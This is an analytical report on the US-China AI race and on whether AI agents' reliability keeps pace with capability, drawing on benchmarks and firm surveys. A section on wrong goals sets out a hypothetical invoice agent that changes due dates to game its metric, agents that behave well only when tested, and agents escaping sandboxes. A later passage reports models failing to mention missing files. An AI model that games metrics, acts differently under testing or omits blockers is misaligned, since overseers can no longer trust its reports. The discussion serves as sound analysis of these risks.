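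Graylin models the competition as a stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag together and eat for a month, or each can catch a hare alone and eat for a week. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile only if the other hunter is at least 23% likely to join in (7 days divided by 30). In Graylin's view, the United States is hunting the stag, superintelligence, alone, while China is catching hares by using AI in factories, hospitals and schools.

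The analogy assumes that no one can build AGI alone, just as a lone hunter in the game can't catch the stag. The American labs would dispute that. No comparable rule prevents one company from building AGI without China's help, and the labs are spending as if they can. Graylin's earlier point about copying is stronger, because a country might well build AGI alone and then find that others had copied it within a few months.

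He also argues that sensible rules on safety, privacy and security wouldn't slow America down and would make the spread of AI less chaotic. Without such rules, he says, public fear will hold back adoption. This is one of the few places where a critic of the race links wider use of AI to guardrails, though his argument rests on public opinion, not on buyers' demand for dependable agents.

Graylin writes that armed forces need models that are certified, tested and fitted to the task more than they need the newest one. He cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude for operations against Iran, partly because certification can take over a year. This supports the idea that users with the most to lose will accept an older model if someone has tested it. But Graylin considers the delay a structural disadvantage for the United States, so in this case, at least, he thinks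 checking does slow things down.

The best-known criticism of the race toward AGI is *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, a 2025 Foreign Affairs essay by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. It makes two arguments that are easily confused. The first is that the US government should not let the pursuit of AGI come at the expense of adopting the AI that already exists. The second is that superintelligence is probably not imminent and AGI might never exist.

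Horowitz and Kahn support their argument about priorities with the history of technology. Nikolaus Otto built his combustion engine in 1876, decades before cars were common, and the early car market was led by Ford, an American company whose advantage was in production rather than engines. They want the government to train its staff, modernize its data systems and buy AI at scale, so that private firms can see working examples. They accept that some spending, such as on power supply or research, serves both adoption and AGI.

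Their doubts about progress have not held up. In September 2025 they listed shallow reasoning and brittle generalization among the leading models' unsolved problems and took GPT-5 as a sign of incremental improvement. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematical results followed thirteen months later, and the longest task horizon measured by METR grew from about an hour in early 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026. These results make it unwise to plan on the assumption that general intelligence is a myth.

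Most of the claim about priorities holds even without the doubts. A hospital still has to connect an agent to its records, train its staff and decide who answers for mistakes, however capable the model is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability paper by Rabanser and colleagues, make a version of the argument that relies less on predictions of slow progress. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they argue that AGI isn't a clear threshold that anyone can act on and that AI's effects will depend on long-term diffusion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise held that the countries that bridge the gap between invention and adoption will benefit most, regardless of benchmark results.

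But the two claims aren't fully independent. If AGI is decades away, spending on it mostly takes money from adoption. If stronger systems are close, a lead of a few months could be worth far more than it was for engine makers, especially if AI, unlike Otto's engine, speeds up the research that produces its successor. People who accept the critics' view of priorities in 2026 therefore need a reason to think that this feedback will be weak or that rivals will catch up regardless. Graylin gives a reason to expect rivals to catch up, while Horowitz and Kahn mostly relied on there being plenty of time.

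### Developers that want both

The national contrast weakens when one looks at individual companies. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds Chinese firms competing on efficiency, adoption and putting AI in cars, phones and robots. It attributes this partly to state policy and partly to necessity, because American export controls and smaller budgets keep Chinese firms from matching American computing power. A company that builds for use because it can't get enough chips has not necessarily concluded that guardrails are worthwhile, and it might pursue general intelligence instead if it could get more chips.

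The Brookings commentary also gives an example of a buyer who values speed and price as well as quality. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model, which he praised as "very good" and "fast and cheap". In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including one to integrate AI into the economy.

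Brookings names two Chinese exceptions to the lack of interest in AGI. One is Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. TechNode (2025) reported that at a conference in September 2025, Wu set out three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence: general intelligence, then autonomous action, then systems that improve themselves. In the same speech, he promoted Qwen as the "Android of the AI era" and described a three-year infrastructure plan worth 380 billion yuan ($52 billion). According to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu thinks the purpose of AGI is to free people from 80% of routine work.

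Agents are the middle stage of Wu's roadmap. Alibaba can sell them to shopkeepers this year and regard them as progress toward superintelligence, and it rents out computing power for both. (A cloud company has an obvious interest in predicting that everyone will need a great deal more computing.)

The other exception is Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. The company's managers have told potential investors that they will put groundbreaking research ahead of short-term commercialization, and Liang has pledged to pursue AGI, according to Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. The investors in its $7 billion first round included a national AI fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for the sector, and Tencent, the maker of QClaw. So the Chinese state and a company that sells agents to the public are helping to fund a laboratory that says it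 wants general intelligence first.

Liang may have gone into more detail in a four-hour meeting with investors. A supposed transcript of it spread online in July 2026. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relays an account of the transcript by the state-owned outlet Yicai, and Momentum Works, a Singapore-based consultancy, published a translation of selected answers. Liang hasn't confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it when Fan and Li wrote.

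If the transcript is genuine, it is unusually direct evidence that a race toward general intelligence rewards something other than reliability. Liang concedes that hallucination, the tendency of models to present false information as fact, hurts users, and he says better training could fix it. But he considers it a product problem and not a priority. He says DeepSeek's next models are meant first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because a model that speeds up its own development is the fastest route to AGI.

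Other answers in Momentum Works' translation suggest building for use. Liang wants a coding agent before any other kind because it can do so much, and many customers want one too. He expects that whatever helps DeepSeek will probably help others. His fallback, if technical progress stopped, is for the company to support itself by selling access to its models. A model meant to speed up DeepSeek's own research also has to be reliable enough not to mislead the researchers.

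Beijing has made a smaller move in the same direction. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, calls for exploring paths toward AGI. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from Tse's organization, says this is the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo session in 2023. It adds that the Chinese term can also mean "general artificial intelligence", which may not carry the same associations. The plan still focuses mainly on putting AI to productive use. On the day the government submitted the draft, it also promised faster adoption of agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

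This qualifies Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 finding that there was no sign China's leaders had made AGI a national priority. Official policy now addresses AGI, though "exploring pathways" is a far smaller commitment than a Manhattan Project.

In the United States the overlap is at least as large. OpenAI and Anthropic earn large revenues from agents, particularly for programming, and most teams that run agents in production build on frontier models from labs like these. The same general model can answer a mathematician's questions in one harness and file expense claims in another. An American product can also build on a Chinese model. Graylin notes that the coding tool Cursor based one of its models on Kimi K2.5, from the lab Moonshot.

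Even if one model serves both purposes, a developer has to choose between them when they compete for the same engineers or computing time. For example, it may have to decide whether to spend the next month of training on harder problems or on getting the easy ones right every time. Liang's reported answer on hallucination is one of the few clear public statements of such a choice. Mission statements and national plans are almost never that specific.

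### Accidents and wrong goals

American and Chinese experts also tend to worry about different risks. American experts often fear that an agent will slip out of control, for instance by evading limits on its resources or acquiring more through gray markets, according to Geopolitechs. Many Chinese experts answer that these scenarios assume unlimited resources and permissions. They argue that in practice people can cap an agent's computing and credit, restrict its access and switch it off. The 15th Five-Year Plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as concrete risks.

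The division only partly follows national lines. China's Cyberspace Administration lists loss of control over an agent's behavior as a risk, alongside privacy leaks and unauthorized actions. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the Chinese security company Qi-Anxin, warned in March 2026 that AI could escape human control as it gains superhuman abilities and wider permissions. His assumption about permissions is plausible, because OpenClaw can do little without broad access to a user's computer.

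The disagreement rests on a distinction between reliability and alignment. A system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users intend. An agent that overwrites a file it was trying to move has a reliability problem, whereas one that successfully pursues the wrong goal has an alignment problem, which the usual measures of reliability can miss completely.

Suppose a firm tells an agent to keep the number of overdue invoices at zero. In training, the agent was rewarded whenever the overdue count fell, and it learned that changing the due dates works better than paying the bills. It does this every month, while the suppliers wait for their money. If the firm scores it on the overdue count, the agent succeeds ten times out of ten, so its pass^10 is 100%. It can also be well calibrated. When it reports a 99% chance of ending the month with nothing overdue, it is right 99% of the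 time.

A better test would catch this one, since the firm could check its bank statements. It is harder to catch an agent that can tell when someone is testing it and behaves as intended only then. Running the test 100 times instead of ten would produce 100 good results and more misplaced confidence. An erratic agent with a bad goal tends to reveal the problem, while a consistent one builds a good record that leads a firm to give it control of the bank account.

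Controllability helps with both problems in a way that consistency doesn't. A spending cap, or a rule in the accounting software that stops the agent from editing due dates, works whether the agent would have done the wrong thing by mistake or on purpose. This is the strongest part of the Chinese experts' answer, but each limit has to hold against the agent it restrains. An agent that is good at finding software flaws and has a reason to look for them might escape a sandbox that would contain a merely error-prone one.

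Supporters of building for use can reply that controlling today's agents is practice for controlling stronger ones. Engineers learn where to put permissions and how to interrupt a task halfway, while testing firms and regulators get experience with real incidents. China's May policy calls for outside testing of agents and for tools that detect, block and recover from their improper behavior. A country would want both if its AI became much more capable. Graylin includes this idea in his stag hunt, in which the two countries would spread existing AI first, then pursue superintelligence jointly once they know more about managing its dangers.

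The practice is real but partial, because most of it comes from agents that fail by accident and don't try to avoid detection. Defending against prompt injection does give engineers practice against a determined opponent, but that opponent is a person outside the system, not the model. Graylin's sequence also depends on everyone waiting for the second step. Wu has already published a roadmap to superintelligence, and the American labs aren't planning to stop at agents for tasks like filing invoices, so the institutions would have to learn at least as fast as the models improve.

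## Controlled tests: whether reliability has kept up with capability

Between early 2024 and mid-2026, AI agents became much more accurate on standard tests but only slightly more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University found this by repeatedly testing 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same tasks. If they are right, a company that races for capability can't assume reliability will follow. But the finding depends heavily on how they measured reliability, and one of their main measures can fall while an agent becomes more useful.

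### How the Princeton tests worked

The group used two existing benchmarks, tau-bench and GAIA. In tau-bench, an agent works as an airline's customer service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings, and changes, cancels or refunds them. It succeeds only if the airline's database ends up exactly as it should. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26. The group also used 165 questions from GAIA, which take several steps of web browsing, reading files or running code. People typically get more than 90% of GAIA questions right.

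Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, written the way a hurried person types, with typos and "pls". They changed date formats and field names in the data. They made 20% of the agent's calls to outside tools fail, mostly with timeouts and server errors, but the test allowed up to three retries, and at the published recovery rates only about 2% of calls would fail for good. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they had another model, GPT-4o, search the record of the run for broken rules.

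From all this they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Dimension | What the metrics capture |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of the agent's accuracy survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
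| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breach is |

An agent's confidence reports can be well calibrated without discriminating between its successes and failures. If an agent gets 70% of its tasks right and reports 70% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help a user decide which tasks to check. If it instead reported 95% when it had succeeded and 30% when it had failed, the user would know to check the low-confidence tasks.

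### A score that can fall as an agent improves

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p. The variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 1/4, when the agent succeeds half the time. Rabanser and colleagues express the variance as a share of that maximum and subtract it from 1:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

They then average the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time scores 0.36 on it, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.04. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, the same as one that always succeeds, because the score is designed to measure only whether a user can predict the outcome. If an airline agent approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two, on identical facts, the airline has a problem whichever answer is correct.

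Oddly, however, this formula can lower an agent's consistency score when the agent starts completing tasks it used to always fail. Suppose an old agent always completes four of ten tasks and never completes the other six. Its accuracy is 40% and its consistency is 1. A new agent also always completes the first four, but completes each of the other six 80% of the time. Its accuracy is higher, at 88%, but its consistency is only about 0.62.

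Most buyers would want the new agent. On a task picked at random from the ten, it has about a 60% chance of succeeding five times in a row, against 40% for the old one. Only a buyer who knew which four tasks were safe, and needed nothing else done, would have no reason to switch. So a flat consistency score doesn't prove that newer models are no more dependable, since some may be partway through learning tasks that older models failed every time.

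### What averages do to rare disasters

The safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the breaches are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation

Low-severity breaches have a weight of 0.25, medium ones 0.5 and high ones 1. An agent that commits a medium breach in 5% of its tasks scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, close to the maximum of 1, even though exposing a customer's personal data can count as a medium breach.

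An agent that commits a minor breach in 10% of its tasks also scores 0.975, as does one that wipes a database in 2.5% of its tasks, or 250 times in 10,000 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues know this, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate matter that good results elsewhere can't offset.

The tests include too few runs to detect rare disasters reliably, and no formula can fix that. On tau-bench, five attempts at each of 26 tasks give 130 ordinary runs per model. If an agent had an independent 1-in-200 chance of doing something disastrous on each run, there would be a 52% chance of seeing no disaster in those 130 runs. The same agent would produce about 50 disasters in 10,000 customer conversations.

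### What got better and what didn't

Overall reliability in the study is the simple average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It rose moderately on tau-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the fixed set of tools in tau-bench's airline tasks makes steady behavior easier, whereas the open web in GAIA gives an agent many more ways to go wrong.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever a model allowed it, so some of the variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Their costs also varied a lot on GAIA, which makes budgeting hard. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and doesn't use the same one every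 time.

Tool faults and changed data formats had little effect on most models' performance, but rewording requests had more. Most of the leading models coped well with a casually typed request on tau-bench, but the same kind of rewording made several models much less accurate on GAIA. An airline agent that slightly misreads a request still has only a few actions to choose from, whereas a web research agent may start an entirely different search and build each later step on the misreading.

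Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models, but even recent agents were mostly overconfident on tau-bench. Discrimination improved somewhat on tau-bench, but most models' confidence there was still no better than chance at picking out failures, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. On GAIA, most models had some ability to pick out failures, but newer models were no better at it and a few were worse. A firm using such an agent might know roughly how many of its 1,000 invoices are wrong without knowing which ones.

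The most encouraging result was that the newest models broke rules much less often, and serious breaches were rare. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, such as a charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone planning to let an agent pay suppliers.

Checking separately whether the agent followed the rules also caught failures that an ordinary score misses. An agent can change the right booking without verifying the caller's identity, and tau-bench's check of the final database would count that as a success. Pan and colleagues would also count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by unsound reasoning. A firm that audits its decisions might want that stricter standard, but grading reasoning is harder than checking a database.

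### Which gains come with accuracy

Some of the improvement in predictability follows mathematically from higher accuracy. The study measures predictability with a Brier score, calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure). If an agent reports the same confidence on every task, equal to its true success rate a, it scores 1 − a(1 − a). An agent that is right 70% of the time would score 0.79, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 0.91. The second agent scores higher even though neither agent's confidence helps distinguish the tasks it got right from those it got wrong.

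Robustness has the opposite problem, because two of its three metrics were already near their maximum for most models and had little room to improve. The overall score therefore combines some metrics that rise with accuracy, some that can barely rise, and one that may drop as agents become able to do new tasks. The "small improvement" in the headline is real, but it's hard to know how much the score would have risen if reliability had improved a lot. The separate results for rewording and discrimination are better evidence that some aspects of reliability lag behind capability.

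When the researchers put the 24 faulty airline tasks back in, the agents looked less predictable and less safe, partly because errors in the answer key caused confident, correct answers to be marked wrong. Consistency didn't change in any regular way, so bad grading probably doesn't explain why it was low.

The study has other limits. It covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and a better harness might have made the agents more reliable. GPT-4o, which judged the safety violations, can make mistakes. The tests didn't include attacks on the agents, so the robustness scores don't cover prompt injection. Developers sometimes need to allow more randomness to get the best accuracy, so agents in use may be less consistent than the ones in the study.

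### Horizons at 50% and at 80%

METR's time horizons, which now double about every 3.6 months, have grown much faster than anything in the Princeton results. But the 27-hour horizon in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is for 50% success on tasks with checkable answers, and few firms would accept that success rate from an unsupervised agent.

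METR also calculates horizons at 80% success. It fits a curve to each model's results, with one number, h, for the 50% horizon and another, β, for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula in a technical note by METR (2026) is

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The smaller β is, the further the 80% horizon lies below the 50% one. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14 and a half hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%. So the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold in about six months, and the 80% horizon grew only two and a half times. (METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

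These figures appear to fit the pattern that Rabanser and colleagues describe, with capability improving faster than reliability, but the 50% horizon was very uncertain. METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the 50% horizon were 5.3 hours, an 80% horizon of around an hour would be about a fifth as long, almost the same proportion as for GPT-5, and the gap would not have widened.

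METR sees no such gap over the longer run. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still describes the two trends as very similar, and METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same path. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

For a model with a 27-hour horizon, METR's formula implies an 80% horizon of about five hours if success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5, or about two hours if it falls off as it did in the first estimates for Opus 4.6. Either would be a big improvement on 25 minutes, but an 80% success rate is still well below the 96% that the payment agent described earlier needed to break even.

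ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's human completion times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the length of task any given model can handle.

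Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of 2025 were still in the easier range below 30 minutes. If Fithian is right, some of their early growth was easy to achieve, and the growth that buyers now need is harder.

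METR's repeated runs suggest more consistency than the Princeton ones. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The Princeton formula would score that at least 0.67 for consistency, but half of the 0.67 comes from tasks GPT-5 failed every time.

### Work without an answer key

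METR shares Ord's concern that its tasks are unlike most jobs. The agents it tested did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the company's own agents at work. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. These jobs are done inside the same company, often for the same researchers, so a manager could learn very little from an average success rate about which ones to give to the agents.

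*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the extrapolated figures are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Another of Naam's comparisons implies that OpenAI's 80% horizon was about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. If so, an agent that can finish nearly half of its multi-hour assignments meets even the loose standard of 80% success only on tasks of about ten minutes.

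The comparison may be unfair to the agents, because Naam's extrapolations start from scores on a general index of capability rather than from METR's own tests of the same models. Real assignments can also be impossible, because a file is missing or the idea behind them is wrong. If a quarter of the assignments at a given length were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at that length. Naam discusses this objection. But impossible assignments are a normal part of office work, and an agent that can't recognize one will waste time on it or, worse, claim to have finished.

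The research group Epoch AI graded agents by hand on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's capability index, but Astra averaged 65% against the employee standard and Fable scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center.

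These grades measure the quality of the work, not whether an agent would do it equally well five times in a row. But two models with nearly the same index score differed by 17 points, so buyers who choose by the index may get worse work than they expect. Hong also found that models tended to stick with their first attempt at research tasks and to prefer their own output to better work by people. A firm therefore could not rely on such an agent to review its own work as a way to save money.

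METR has also started testing judgment. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

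### Guesses and missing files

An agent that fails is much less dangerous if it admits to it, and here the most capable models don't always do best. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, has a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. It looks at the questions a model couldn't answer correctly and counts how often the model guessed instead of declining to answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A few weeks earlier it had measured 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. (The models ran at different effort settings.)

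Imagine two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right. With a guessing rate of 59%, the first gives about 24 wrong answers and declines 16 questions. At 4%, the second gives one or two wrong answers and declines the rest. Their accuracy is identical. For the payment agent, whose errors cost far more than a question to a clerk, the second habit would be worth far more than a few extra points of accuracy. (Answering quiz questions isn't the same as making payments, of course, and a model that declines to guess at a date might still press on with a doubtful transfer.)

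OpenAI found a related problem in its own new models. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), it reported that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A manager who receives a report based on nine of ten files, with no mention of the missing one, has no reason to check it.

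Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The upgrade made one kind of reliability worse while improving another, and the fix came from the software around the model. A customer who used the same model without those instructions might not see the same reduction.

### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway. They agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent and could report total confidence without ever being wrong. But today's agents, they reply, are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can differ in reliability as much as the two invoice agents did.

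Under their own formula, greater capability forces consistency upward, but most of the increase comes when an agent is already close to perfect. If its average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², because the average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the original numbers' average. The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%. An agent with 80% accuracy could therefore score anywhere from 0.36, if it has the same 20% chance of failing every task, to 1, if it always fails the same fifth of them.

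Rabanser and colleagues also expect agents to stay far from perfect, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. This part of their reply is weaker, as a company's own work, such as processing invoices, doesn't get harder when benchmarks do. An agent's success rate on a fixed job may rise from 80% to 99% within a few model generations, with reliability as a by-product. METR's lengthening 80% horizons are evidence that this happens. The reply applies better to buyers who give each new model longer and riskier work, since they may keep seeing the failures that occur at the edge of what agents can do.

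More consistency is not always better. An agent that suggests the same ten product names every time is consistent but not very useful. Training for consistency may also discourage a model from exploring new approaches, which is how it finds better ones. In such cases, developers have to choose between consistency and capability.

Rabanser and colleagues suspect that calibration and rule-following improved because companies deliberately trained for them, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret. If they are right, the laboratories that say they are racing toward general intelligence have also been working on reliability, not only on capability. The laboratories have had less success, or have tried less hard, at making an agent do the same thing twice and recognize which of its answers are wrong, and these two failings create the most checking for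 buyers.

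## Surveys and usage records: how much freedom people give agents

In 2025, most firms that used agents let them take only a few steps at a time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, researchers from several universities, IBM and the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo interviewed 20 teams that run agents and collected 306 survey responses between April and November of that year. The main results come from the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. About 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. When asked how they check the output, 74% of respondents said that people review it and 52% said that another model does; they could choose both.

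### Why teams give up capability for control

An agent that plans its own steps can handle requests nobody foresaw, but it can also fail in ways that engineers didn't foresee and so couldn't test for. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams therefore fix the sequence of steps in advance. One team's agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The team can test each stage separately, and whoever reviews a case knows where to look for a mistake, but the agent can't handle a case that needs a fourth stage.

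Teams accept that trade in large part because their testing is poor. Fifteen of the 20 have no set of test cases with known answers, and building one can take months where the data is confidential. Mistakes can also surface late, as with the insurance agent, whose errors may show up only as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Several teams found that agents made mistakes more often as tasks grew more complex, especially when they had to combine different kinds of data. Only one team lets its agent explore without a fixed plan, and it does so in a sandbox with strict automatic tests.

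Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams use closed models, mostly the strongest ones on sale at the time, because running them costs very little compared with a doctor's or senior engineer's time. Two thirds of the deployed agents in the survey are allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams put quality and reliability ahead of speed.

That comes close to the evidence needed to support the economic argument, which is a buyer who accepts a slower or more expensive agent because it fails less often. But the teams gave up little by waiting five minutes for an agent, because the alternative was usually a person who needed hours. A buyer who cared only about capability would also have chosen the same models. The customers supplied most of the control, and 17 of them wrote their own software around the model. A laboratory could therefore win their business by racing for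 capability and leaving the guardrails to them.

Switching to a stronger model can break a working agent, because engineers write their prompts, tests and surrounding software to suit how one model behaves. Suppose the old model tends to miss discrepancies in a claim, so the engineers add a stern instruction to flag every one. A new model that follows instructions more exactly would then flag hundreds of rounding differences and send every claim to a nurse. Some teams avoid this by running older models alongside newer ones.

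The survey's percentages deserve less weight than the interviews. Respondents could skip any question, so the 68% comes from 60 people and the 74% from 31. The finding that reliability is the top challenge comes from 29 people, 11 of whom ranked "core technical performance" first. That category also includes speed, scale and computing resources, so fewer than 11 may have meant reliability. Even if the 29 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true share from about 20% to 56%.

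The sample also wasn't random. The researchers recruited through their professional networks and events linked to Berkeley, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They studied agents that were in use, so firms that tried an agent and gave up are missing. The researchers present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

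### Larger surveys of firms in 2026

Later surveys cover many more firms, and their results differ on how much freedom agents have. In some, firms report tight limits. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry anything out. The Indian technology services company Infosys and HfS Research surveyed 500 large firms. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents do simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data.

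Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) quotes the Infosys report's conclusion that "enterprises are choosing reliability over reach". The September article also quotes Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI, who recommends using several narrow agents rather than one with full access, so that a wrong decision does less damage. Arun Ramchandran, the chief executive of the engineering firm QBurst, thinks most firms should use cheaper, less capable models for now. If firms followed his advice, the market would reward something other than greater capability. The teams interviewed in 2025 had instead bought the strongest models they could.

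Firms in other surveys give agents much more freedom. Oxford Economics and EY, a consulting and accounting firm, surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 41% said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. In another survey, more than half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI can act on its own (Pogorelec, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, 2026).

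Both pictures could be accurate. An executive who knows of one agent that approves refunds can truthfully say that agents approve material decisions, even if the company's other 50 agents only look things up. The surveys also reached different industries, and an executive may know less about an agent's permissions than the engineer who set them. (EY sells advice on controlling AI, so it has a reason to look for gaps in control.)

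If the 6% is even roughly right, it counts against the claim that buyers pay for control, because many organizations evidently gave agents authority before putting controls in place. EY did find a link between connected controls and reported savings, which suggests that controls may save money, but well-managed organizations could simply be better at both controlling agents and saving money.

Some firms may be becoming more cautious about giving agents freedom. The technology news site VentureBeat asked firms with autonomous agents whether they let them make certain changes to live systems after automated tests alone, with no human review. In August, 56% already did or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July, according to Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. A drop of 19 points in a month is suspiciously large, and different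 people may have answered each time. Controls can also cause delays. In an IBM survey of 1,667 executives, 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed something they wanted AI to do, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

### What users and the public say

Unreliability was also the most common worry among people who use Anthropic's Claude. In December 2025, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 of them about what they wanted from AI and what they feared. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 26.7% raised unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. People could raise several concerns, but nearly three quarters didn't mention unreliability. Many of the complaints were about invented facts, fake citations and the effort of checking answers,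 which are problems with chatbots as much as with agents.

The general public is warier of agents. The polling company YouGov asked 1,287 American adults in the same month what they would never trust AI to do, and 68% chose acting on their behalf "without reviewing each action". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's platform economy is an AI deployment engine* reports this as 68% who distrust AI acting on their behalf, which is a stronger claim. The 68% would include someone who lets an agent book flights but wants to see each booking first. When YouGov asked a separate sample directly whether they trusted AI to make decisions or take actions, 53% said no and 18% said yes.

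Questions about money get similar answers. In another YouGov poll, 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. An agent that asks before it pays could therefore appeal to the 24%, who would reject an unsupervised one, but for now it would not win over the 56%.

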